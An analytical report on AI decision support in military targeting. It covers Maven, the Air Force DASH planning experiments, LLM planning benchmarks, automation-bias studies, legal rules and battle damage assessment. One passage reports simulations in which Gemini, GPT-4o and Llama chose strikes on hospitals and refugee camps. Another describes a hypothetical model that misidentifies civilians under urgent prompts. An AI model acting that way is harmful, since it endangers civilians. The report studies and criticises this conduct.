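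The formula also takes its inputs as certain. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that target 2 is still in military use, and the planner halves its value to 3. The plan that was best now leaves 3.9, while sending both weapons to target 1 leaves 3.6. The doubt alone reverses the ranking, before anyone counts the harm of hitting a building that has become a school. Errors in the weapon probabilities can do the same. If B really destroys target 1 only 40% of the time, the supposedly best plan leaves 7.8 and the double strike leaves 7.2. (Forces can revise these probabilities using the results of earlier strikes.)

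### What language models add

An assignment program needs its targets, weapons and probabilities as numbers, whereas a language model lets the user start with a sentence. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gives the example of asking for every missile launcher near a hospital. Users can also set alerts, such as one for every photo taken near a particular base.

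These tools usually translate a request such as "find launchers near hospitals" into a database query, so "near" has to become a distance. A radius of 200 metres might return three launchers, while a radius of one kilometre might return 30. If the screen doesn't show the radius, the user may assume that a list of three is complete. The query can also miss launchers near any hospital that isn't on the list of hospitals it uses.

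Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and identify patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. A course of action is a fuller proposal than a ranked list of assets. According to Klare, Stanley said the courses of action from MSS cover the unit, the munitions and the direction of attack.

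Drafting such plans by hand usually takes around 40 specialists, including intelligence officers, weapons experts and logistics managers, according to The Decoder's summary. If new intelligence shows that the target is farther away, they may need a different aircraft, which changes the crew roster, the flight plan and the fuel. The Journal reported that AI can process these linked changes instantly. Ordinary planning software can also recalculate fuel, but a language model can read the reports and orders, which are mostly prose, and write the revised plan.

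Drawing on unpublished Palantir documentation, CSIS describes several MSS tools of this type. One analyses documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets staff build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Klare writes that commanders could use MSS with Anthropic's Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

A ranking from a language model is harder to audit than one from a formula. An inspector who reads the assignment formula can see that it has no term for civilian harm. A language model has no written list of terms and weights, and its ranking may change when the user rewords the request. It can generate reasons for its ranking, but they may not match the calculation that produced it.

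The best-known figure for the benefit comes from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, whom CSIS cites. The official said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS does not report what the official measured or whether accuracy changed. If "targeting" means the whole process, a fivefold gain would be hard to achieve. For example, if the process took 100 minutes and people spent 30 of them checking the evidence, cutting the other 70 minutes to zero would make it only 3.3 times faster. A fivefold gain would also require cutting the checks to 20 minutes or less. The official may have meant only the steps that the software performs.

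### Machine plans against human plans

The US Air Force has published more about machine-made plans than the Maven program has. Since 2025, it has run experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams spend about two weeks building a tool for one step of battle management, with feedback from the officers and airmen who would use it. In the first experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, crews worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. This order favours the software because the crews had more practice by the second run.

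In July 2025, DASH-2 tested the step the Air Force calls "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

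Officials gave different figures for the gain. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said an algorithm generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, whereas operators took 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). That would make the algorithm 120 times faster, with about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the gain at 16 times the speed and 30 times the quantity (DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). The two men may have been describing different tools, or one may have included the time people took to choose an option.

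Not all the options would have worked. The general cited software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. Leaving out the weather is the same type of failure as leaving out harm, because a factor the software doesn't consider can't lower an option's rank. The Air Force said the tools' error rates were similar to those of humans, and that a single fix to one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

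At a 70% validity rate, about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Checking them all would take 100 hours at a minute each, which is impractical, so the user needs the first few entries to be valid. If errors were independent and spread evenly through the list, the top three would all be valid 34% of the time with a 70% validity rate and 73% of the time with a 90% rate. The Air Force has not published a separate validity rate for the top of the list.

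DASH-3, in September 2025, produced the most favourable comparison. The task was to generate complete courses of action, for example for an airstrike, for moving aircraft away from a damaged base, or for protecting a disabled ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The Air Force's account (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*) gives these results:

| | People without the tools | AI tools |
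|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% is the score of the best of the seven teams' tools, and the account does not give the other six scores. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The account also omits the number of plans. If the human figure came from 25 plans, sampling error alone would be about 20 percentage points either way.

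Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not the naval, space or electronic-warfare parts of the scenario, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Because the experiment was unclassified, participants also had to use approximations of their usual weapons data.

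People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of each weapon's chance of success against given targets. People forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could read them. Operators introduced weather by hand, as announced events such as an airfield closure, so the experiment was a weak test of whether developers had fixed the cloud problem from DASH-2. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

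The results are good evidence that software can combine a large, clean set of facts faster and more reliably than stressed people who are new to the problem. They are much weaker evidence about experienced staff working in their own field, or about uncleaned data.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools from different companies. One identified objects, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a participating captain as saying that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice by then, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a later official account of the series, describes how the competing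 companies' software fitted together but does not report what share of the plans were workable.

### Language models as military planners

Researchers outside the armed forces have tested language models on messier problems. At the University of Oxford, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. In each, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country chose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, as well as strikes on military targets, sites with both military and civilian uses, and purely civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

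All three models attacked civilian sites in some simulations: Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Their choices also became more harmful as the crises went on. The average simulated casualty value of strikes on civilian and dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often unlawful strikes would be proposed in a real headquarters. The models were playing governments rather than assisting a staff, no lawyer or commander reviewed their choices, and the menu included the civilian targets. The three models are also old. The gap between them is more informative, because they all received the same scenarios and menu. Replacing one language model with another can therefore change what a planning tool proposes, even if the rest of the software stays the same. This applies directly to MSS,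 whose vendors have had to replace Claude.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a course of action. Each model received ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Military planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements across ten such scenarios. Another language model used them to grade the briefs, after the researchers had checked its verdicts against those of four qualified planners.

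The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that combined several facts, and 33% for judgements the model had to infer. The models scored lowest, at 31%, on saying what information the commander would still need, and were also weak at identifying upcoming decisions. Giving models more reasoning effort changed their scores little and in no consistent direction.

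About 60% of the failures were outright omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". In each brief, the models also made three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. About two of these were critical. The content filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off nine of its briefs mid-sentence, including all of its briefs for one scenario.

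The planners graded briefs but wrote none, so the test has no human baseline, and their own staffs might also miss many of the 1,257 points. The four planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 verdicts they all graded. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which Drinkall lists as a contractor on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft plans with language models, so the company has an interest in the field. However, it has released the documents, briefs and verdicts for others to check.

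The 62% is consistent with the 97% from Las Vegas. In DASH-3 the problem was already defined and the briefing supplied the weapons data, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether a model could define the problem from the documents. A course of action can be workable even if the analysis behind it left out a constraint. Every sentence in the plan may be correct, so a reviewer has to go back to the source documents to find the omission, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save.

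## Where humans approve, and what they can catch

Several people can usually stop a strike, but they don't all see the same evidence. An image analyst looks at a video frame, a lawyer reads a file, and a commander may see only a summary of both. The errors each person can catch depend on what they are shown and how long they have to review it.

### Points where a person can stop the chain

MSS carries a strike request from the intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets and then to the firing unit, according to Probasco. The table lists the main decisions along the way. Units divide the work differently, and one person may make several of these decisions.

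| Decision | What the person sees | Errors they can catch | Errors they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a label | An image with a box around an object | A farm lorry labelled as a launcher | A launcher that the model did not detect |
| Validate a target | The target record and the intelligence behind it | Sources that contradict each other | An old error that every source repeats |
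| Review the law and the expected civilian harm | The record, the no-strike list and a harm estimate | A listed hospital, or too many expected deaths | A school that the record calls a warehouse |
| Choose the weapon | Ranked aircraft, launchers and munitions | A bomb too large for the street | A building that is no longer military |
| Authorise the strike | A summary of the earlier steps | A strike that no longer serves the plan | Anything the summary leaves out |
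| Release the weapon | Coordinates, and sometimes a live view | Civilians who have just arrived | A wrong label on an ordinary-looking building |

MSS also tailors what each user sees to their role and clearance. This lets US forces share the platform with allies, but an approver with a lower clearance may not see a report that would have raised doubts.

One bad record can pass several checks, as the estimate of civilian harm shows. Under the usual US method, analysts work out how far the weapon's effects reach from the aim point, identify the buildings within that distance, and look up how many people buildings of each type normally hold by day and by night. If the record calls a school a warehouse, the estimate might be two people instead of 200. The lawyer then weighs the military advantage against two expected deaths, and may approve a strike they would have rejected with the correct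 estimate.

### One approval from sensor to weapon

Software can also reduce the number of approvals. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told Janes about a configuration in which a person approves a target and the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that in trials a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve the targeting information and pass it on. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human stays in the loop, but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting" within the law.

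In one example, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. This is a second human decision, but it is based on the same data as the first if the pilot can't see the target independently.

The account comes from company representatives and a demonstration, and it includes no specific operational strike carried out this way. A single approval is less alarming if staff have already vetted the target and a lawyer has reviewed it. Otherwise, the soldier with the tablet has to answer every question in the table at once, probably with less information than any of the specialists would have had.

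### Seconds per decision

Army leaders hope that MSS will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, Probasco writes, including decisions to dismiss a target. The 18th Airborne Corps has about 20 people in its targeting cell, so at that rate they would have 72 person-seconds for each decision. If three people had to look at each target in turn, they would get 24 seconds each. Army Times describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 decisions an hour, and a commander who personally looked at every one would have 3.6 seconds for each.

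The cell could divide its time unevenly. If it dismissed 800 targets in 20 seconds each, it would have 280 seconds for each of the other 200. That may be enough to compare two existing images, but it's too short to request a new one and wait for it.

Reviewers may already face a high volume of targets. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, a target arrives every 17 seconds on average. A headquarters would need about 35 reviewers on duty at all times for one person to spend ten minutes on each target.

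In another widely repeated estimate, a targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is one every 45 seconds instead of one every 120.

His estimate doesn't show whether he spent less time on judgement. Suppose that without Maven he spent 90 of the 120 seconds collecting information and 30 seconds judging it, and that Maven cut the collecting to ten seconds. At 80 targets an hour, he would have had 35 seconds for judgement, slightly more than before. If he had stayed at 30 targets an hour, he would have had 110 seconds. His superiors' demand for targets determined how much of the time Maven saved went into judgement.

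### The reviewer as a second classifier

A reviewer sorts proposals into right and wrong, so we can measure their performance as we would a detection model's. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 5% of the 900 right ones. The share of approved proposals that are wrong then depends on how many of the 100 the reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | Right proposals rejected | Approved | Share of approved that are wrong |
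|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Has independent evidence, catches 60% | 60 | 45 | 895 | 4.5% |
| Sees the same bad record, catches 10% | 10 | 45 | 945 | 9.5% |

The last reviewer is barely better than no reviewer. This person may be as careful as the other reviewer, but the software based its proposal on the record shown on the screen, so that record supports the proposal.

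The reviewer working from the bad record will also look unhelpful to colleagues, because 45 of that reviewer's 55 objections are mistaken. A busy commander may start to overrule the objections. The reviewer with independent evidence makes 105 objections, and 60 are justified.

Adding reviewers helps only if they can see different evidence. If a second person with fresh evidence also catches 60% of the remaining errors, the share of wrong targets falls from 4.5% to 1.9%. If the second person reads the same file and misses the same 40 errors, the share rises slightly to 4.7%, because this person also rejects some of the remaining correct proposals. A strike can therefore receive five or six approvals but only one effective check.

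### How often people follow wrong advice

Psychologists distinguish two ways of misusing a machine's advice. Automation bias means accepting its output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion means rejecting output that deserves trust. Both can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes that identification as correct.

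*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of automation bias. Participants imagined that they were operating an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but it had told participants only that it could make mistakes.

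In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answers 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72% before the advice and fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, they changed 67% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people changed their answers 65% of the time even when the disagreement came from a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

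Participants could compare the advice only with a fading memory, and they never learned which answers were right. The researchers say they did not intend to model real military procedures. The result is most relevant to a reviewer who has a few seconds and no evidence beyond the software's output.

People do much better when they can check the advice against a picture. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. Many of these changes were improvements, because the advice was sometimes right, so the 23% is not a rate of automation bias. When the advice came from an AI, people with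 a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often, at a predicted rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of switching to its answer was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, based on the paper's statistical model.

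The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, which it treats as algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate their distrust, because the researchers counted any unchanged answer as a rejection. Their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Comparing the two groups also can't show that military training caused the cadets' better results, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

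Australian experiments with simulated battlefield scenes support the idea that visible evidence protects people from being swayed by a model. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants whether to shoot, with or without labels from a vision model. The labels had no significant effect in simple situations, where participants were confident in what they saw.

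In the largest study of serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica they had built of a real targeting system. Participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the algorithm, but that more detailed information removed this difference.

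This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software. But the study compared two sources of a recommendation, so it does not measure how many wrong targets people caught. If the extra detail comes from a false record, it could make people more willing to approve a strike they should reject. Shereshevsky himself calls for caution because this is a single study.

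Research outside the military helps explain the conflicting results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real jobs found much weaker bias or none. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical images, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make its effects more severe. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so better software may make people worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

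In the drone and aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A Maven analyst sees the yellow box before forming an independent answer. None of the three tested whether people notice an object that the software missed.

### Do people decide, or only approve?

Commanders point to human approval when they defend AI targeting. In a March statement quoted by CSET, Admiral Cooper said that humans will always make the final decisions and praised AI for turning work that took hours or days into seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau makes the case more fully in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), writing that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it, and the Army's targeting manual keeps final approval with the commander. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes the same principle in Israel's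 military, where only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

They also argue that speed leaves more time for judgement, and some of the time saved was clearly waste. According to Army Times, passing a target digitally from the algorithm to a Marine missile system took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and later took less than one. Cutting this delay need not leave a reviewer with less time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" users could spend the time saved on larger questions such as compliance with the law.

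Critics accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the approval means much. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Manson told GZERO Media that the speed of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) blames the combination of outdated intelligence and systems built to turn it into decisions faster, with Minab as its example. Fecteau, who shares part of this concern, warns that reviewers may come to confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it.

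The experiments suggest that people can resist bad advice if they have training, something to check it against and enough time. Commanders decide whether reviewers get these, so a claim that "humans decide" needs supporting evidence and details about staffing. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but gives no before-and-after error rates. The Israeli evidence is also in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, think early reports that Lavender reviews took seconds were probably wrong, and that the problem was the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, careful reviewers could still have followed a bad rule.

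### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time or evidence for that judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. MSS in its usual role therefore falls outside it. The boundary is less clear in the configuration Palantir described to Janes, where the same software recommends a target and, once it is approved, passes it to the weapon.

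The law of armed conflict applies regardless of what the software is called. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

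"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A check that is impossible while troops are under fire may be easy when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for 30 years. A commander who requires 1,000 decisions an hour limits which checks reviewers can make, so it would be odd to treat that rate as an outside circumstance that excuses skipping them.

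Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, considers errors that no reasonable check would have found. In his hypothetical case, officers under pressure write urgent prompts to a language model that helps them analyse targets. The model has learned to put speed before accuracy when a prompt is urgent, and it misidentifies civilians. Testing did not reveal this, so the first deaths may be a genuine accident. Kwik argues that once the risk is knowable, the spirit of the law requires armed forces to take all feasible steps to prevent a repeat. He proposes that they report such failures, warn other units and review the system again, but he calls this best practice and does not claim the law clearly demands it. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a "means or method of warfare" and so needs a legal review before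 its first use.

Shereshevsky raises a problem that careful approval of each strike would not solve. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back because they couldn't find or strike every target. Software that finds many more lawful targets removes this limit. He and Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software, such as presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He admits that the enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

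International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A UN group of governmental experts has been negotiating on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Kahn and colleagues report that the group's draft text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. But the group is negotiating on weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so an agreement could leave out most decision-support software. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a broader political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It is not legally binding, but it says states should train the people who use or approve military AI systems to reduce automation bias.

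### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep contractual limits on how the Pentagon used its model, Claude. Their July 2025 agreement restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded in renegotiation that Anthropic drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires defence vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

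Courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, which were made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

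The dispute matters for who can restrict military AI, but a win for Anthropic would have done little to improve human review inside MSS. Anthropic's limit applied to fully autonomous weapons, and a system in which a person approves each strike is not fully autonomous, even if that person has 3.6 seconds and sees only the software's summary. The Pentagon's preferred wording leaves the limits to the law and its own policy, and its main policy on autonomy does not cover decision-support software.

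Replacing Claude also means that reviewers who have learned where it tends to go wrong will have to learn the next model's weaknesses, and until they do, they may look for the wrong errors.

### Ways to catch more errors

Warning reviewers about AI error is easy. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that, in medical experiments, such warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, and that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy. A targeting screen could display that one in ten proposals is wrong rather than that 90% are right. The warning would make reviewers more suspicious, but they would still need evidence to work out which proposals were wrong.

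Dating each fact in the target record separately would help reviewers catch old data, as long as they can't simply bypass a warning about it. Commanders reportedly bypassed such a warning before the Minab strike.

The toy example suggests that independent evidence would help the most, because it raised the share of wrong proposals caught from 10% to 60%. But if a reviewer needs ten minutes to find and study a recent image from another source, 1,000 decisions an hour would require 167 reviewers instead of a cell of 20. A smaller staff could reserve these checks for old records and for targets near homes, or the commander could accept fewer decisions an hour. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that reviewers need training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate recommendations rather than simply approve them.

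A force can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting false proposals among the real ones. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. If a targeting team received 50 false proposals and caught 30, its estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The planted errors would also break up long runs of correct proposals, which might keep reviewers more alert. They need to resemble real mistakes, such as a plausible record that is ten years out of date. They must also never reach a weapon, so where a single approval connects sensor to weapon, the test is safe only in a simulation or a replay of past cases.

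Auditors could also count how often reviewers reject proposals, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show how many approved targets are wrong. Suppose one team receives 1,000 proposals with 100 errors and catches 10% of the errors, while another receives 1,000 with ten errors and catches 60%. If both wrongly reject 5% of the correct proposals, each team rejects about 55, but 9.5% of the first team's approved targets are wrong, compared with 0.4% of the second team's. Auditors could detect the difference by rechecking 200 approved targets from each team against independent evidence, which would turn up about 19 errors in the first sample and about one in the second. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published rejection rates or results from such a recheck.

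## Battle damage assessment

After a human-approved strike, battle damage assessment (BDA) estimates whether the target can still function. The commander needs this estimate because a launcher that still works may need another strike. The evidence is often poor, since smoke or rubble may hide the target and the enemy usually controls the ground around it.

### Three phases and two follow-up judgements

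US doctrine divides the assessment into three phases and adds two judgements that draw on them. The table combines the accounts in Sgro's *Less Is More* (2017), a research paper for an Air Force staff college, and Franzen's *A Bayesian Decision Model for Battle Damage Assessment* (1999).

| Step | Question | Who | Main evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and what did it break? | Targeting analysts | Aircrew reports, weapon video, still images | 1–2 hours |
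| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | Targeting and intelligence staff | Intercepted signals, imagery, other sensor data | 4–6 hours |
| Target system | What can the wider network still do? | Subject experts | All available sources | Days or weeks |
| Munitions effectiveness | Did the weapon and tactics work as expected? | Engineers, tacticians and analysts | Strike data, ideally a site visit | Site visits often wait until the fighting ends |
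| Reattack recommendation | Should the force strike again, and with what? | Analysts advise the commander | The results of the other steps | From the functional report onwards |

The deadlines for the first two reports run from the moment information becomes available. If no aircraft or satellite looks at a target for three days, the first report can arrive on the fourth day and still be on time.

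Suppose a missile hits an air-defence radar. An analyst watches the video, reports a destroyed antenna, and rates the finding as confirmed, probable or possible. Signals staff then notice that the radar has stopped transmitting. It may be broken, or its crew may have switched it off to hide it. In the third phase, experts work out whether neighbouring radars cover the gap. If they do, the strike barely weakened the air defences, even though it destroyed its target.

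The physical scale has fixed criteria for each type of target, and Franzen gives those for a satellite dish. Losing a few panels counts as light damage, and losing 25% to 60% of them, with some bending of the structure, counts as severe. A dish also counts as destroyed if it loses its feedhorn, the small part at the focus that collects the signal, even if most of its panels are intact. If an image is too coarse to show the feedhorn, a useless dish could therefore end up in the lightest class.

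Analysts first estimate the likely damage based on the weapon, the target and its defences. Pilots then report by radio and later in writing, and some weapons send back video. Franzen found that precision weapons had made assessment harder, because they often left little visible damage and commanders wanted many more assessments. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches the Joint Chiefs' assessment method in five days.

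### When nobody looks

The drones and satellites that could assess damage to past targets are also used to find new ones, and planners usually give priority to the search. Sgro writes that US forces collected very little battle damage data during the 2003 invasion of Iraq for this reason. In the nine years to 2016, the military increased the number of surveillance aircraft available to commanders by 600%, yet the Air Force was still meeting less than 30% of commanders' stated requirements.

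If there is no data after a strike, analysts usually leave the assessment blank or enter "unknown". Commanders traditionally assume that such a target still works, which can waste weapons on targets that are already destroyed. For all but high-priority targets, Air Force doctrine lets staff estimate the damage from the weapon's expected effectiveness instead. Sgro supports more use of prediction but gives an example of how it can mislead. Suppose bombs have destroyed three identical targets under clear skies, and cloud hides the fourth. An analyst might assume that the fourth bomb also worked, but the cloud may have made it miss.

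This kind of estimate also repeats the planners' assumption. If they expected an 80% success rate and staff therefore record 80 of 100 unseen targets as destroyed, the database will seem to confirm that rate even though nobody has checked any of the targets.

Sometimes the data exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a Pentagon test program that found assessments scattered across unlinked databases in Korea. During a 2002 exercise there, a mismatch between two versions of a message format caused a 24-hour backlog. Analysts also relied almost entirely on imagery, although the simulation could generate reports from more than 50 other sources. A shared platform such as MSS can link databases, but it can't supply missing observations. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and each target required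 an assessment.

### Errors that do not cancel

Suppose a force strikes 100 targets and disables 70. The assessor recognises 95% of the disabled targets, but also calls 30% of the working ones disabled. The report will therefore count 66.5 targets correctly and 9 wrongly, for a total of 75 or 76. (The halves are averages over many such campaigns.)

The assessment contains 12 or 13 errors, even though its total of 75 disabled targets is close to the true figure of 70. Nine working targets leave the target list and may go on firing. Three or four disabled ones stay on it, and the force strikes them again. Striking a wreck again wastes a missile and may endanger people nearby, while a working air-defence launcher that planners believe destroyed can shoot down the next aircraft.

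The size of the overcount also depends on how well the strikes went. This table applies the same assessor to three campaigns of 100 strikes:

| Really disabled | Correctly reported as disabled | Working, but reported as disabled | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| 70 | 66.5 | 9 | 75.5 |
| 90 | 85.5 | 3 | 88.5 |

The assessor slightly understates the best result and overstates the worst by 16 targets. A weapon that performs badly therefore looks better than it is, and that is when the commander most needs an accurate assessment.

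If the force knows the assessor's error rates, it can correct the total. It subtracts the 30 false reports that would occur if every target still worked, then divides by the difference between the two rates: (75.5 − 30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 70. This gives the number of disabled targets but doesn't identify the nine that were reported disabled and still work. To learn the error rates, somebody has to recheck a sample of targets with better evidence.

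In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Many crews had hit something, but most of what they hit seems to have been decoys or vehicles, such as tanker trucks, that looked like launchers on the sensors.

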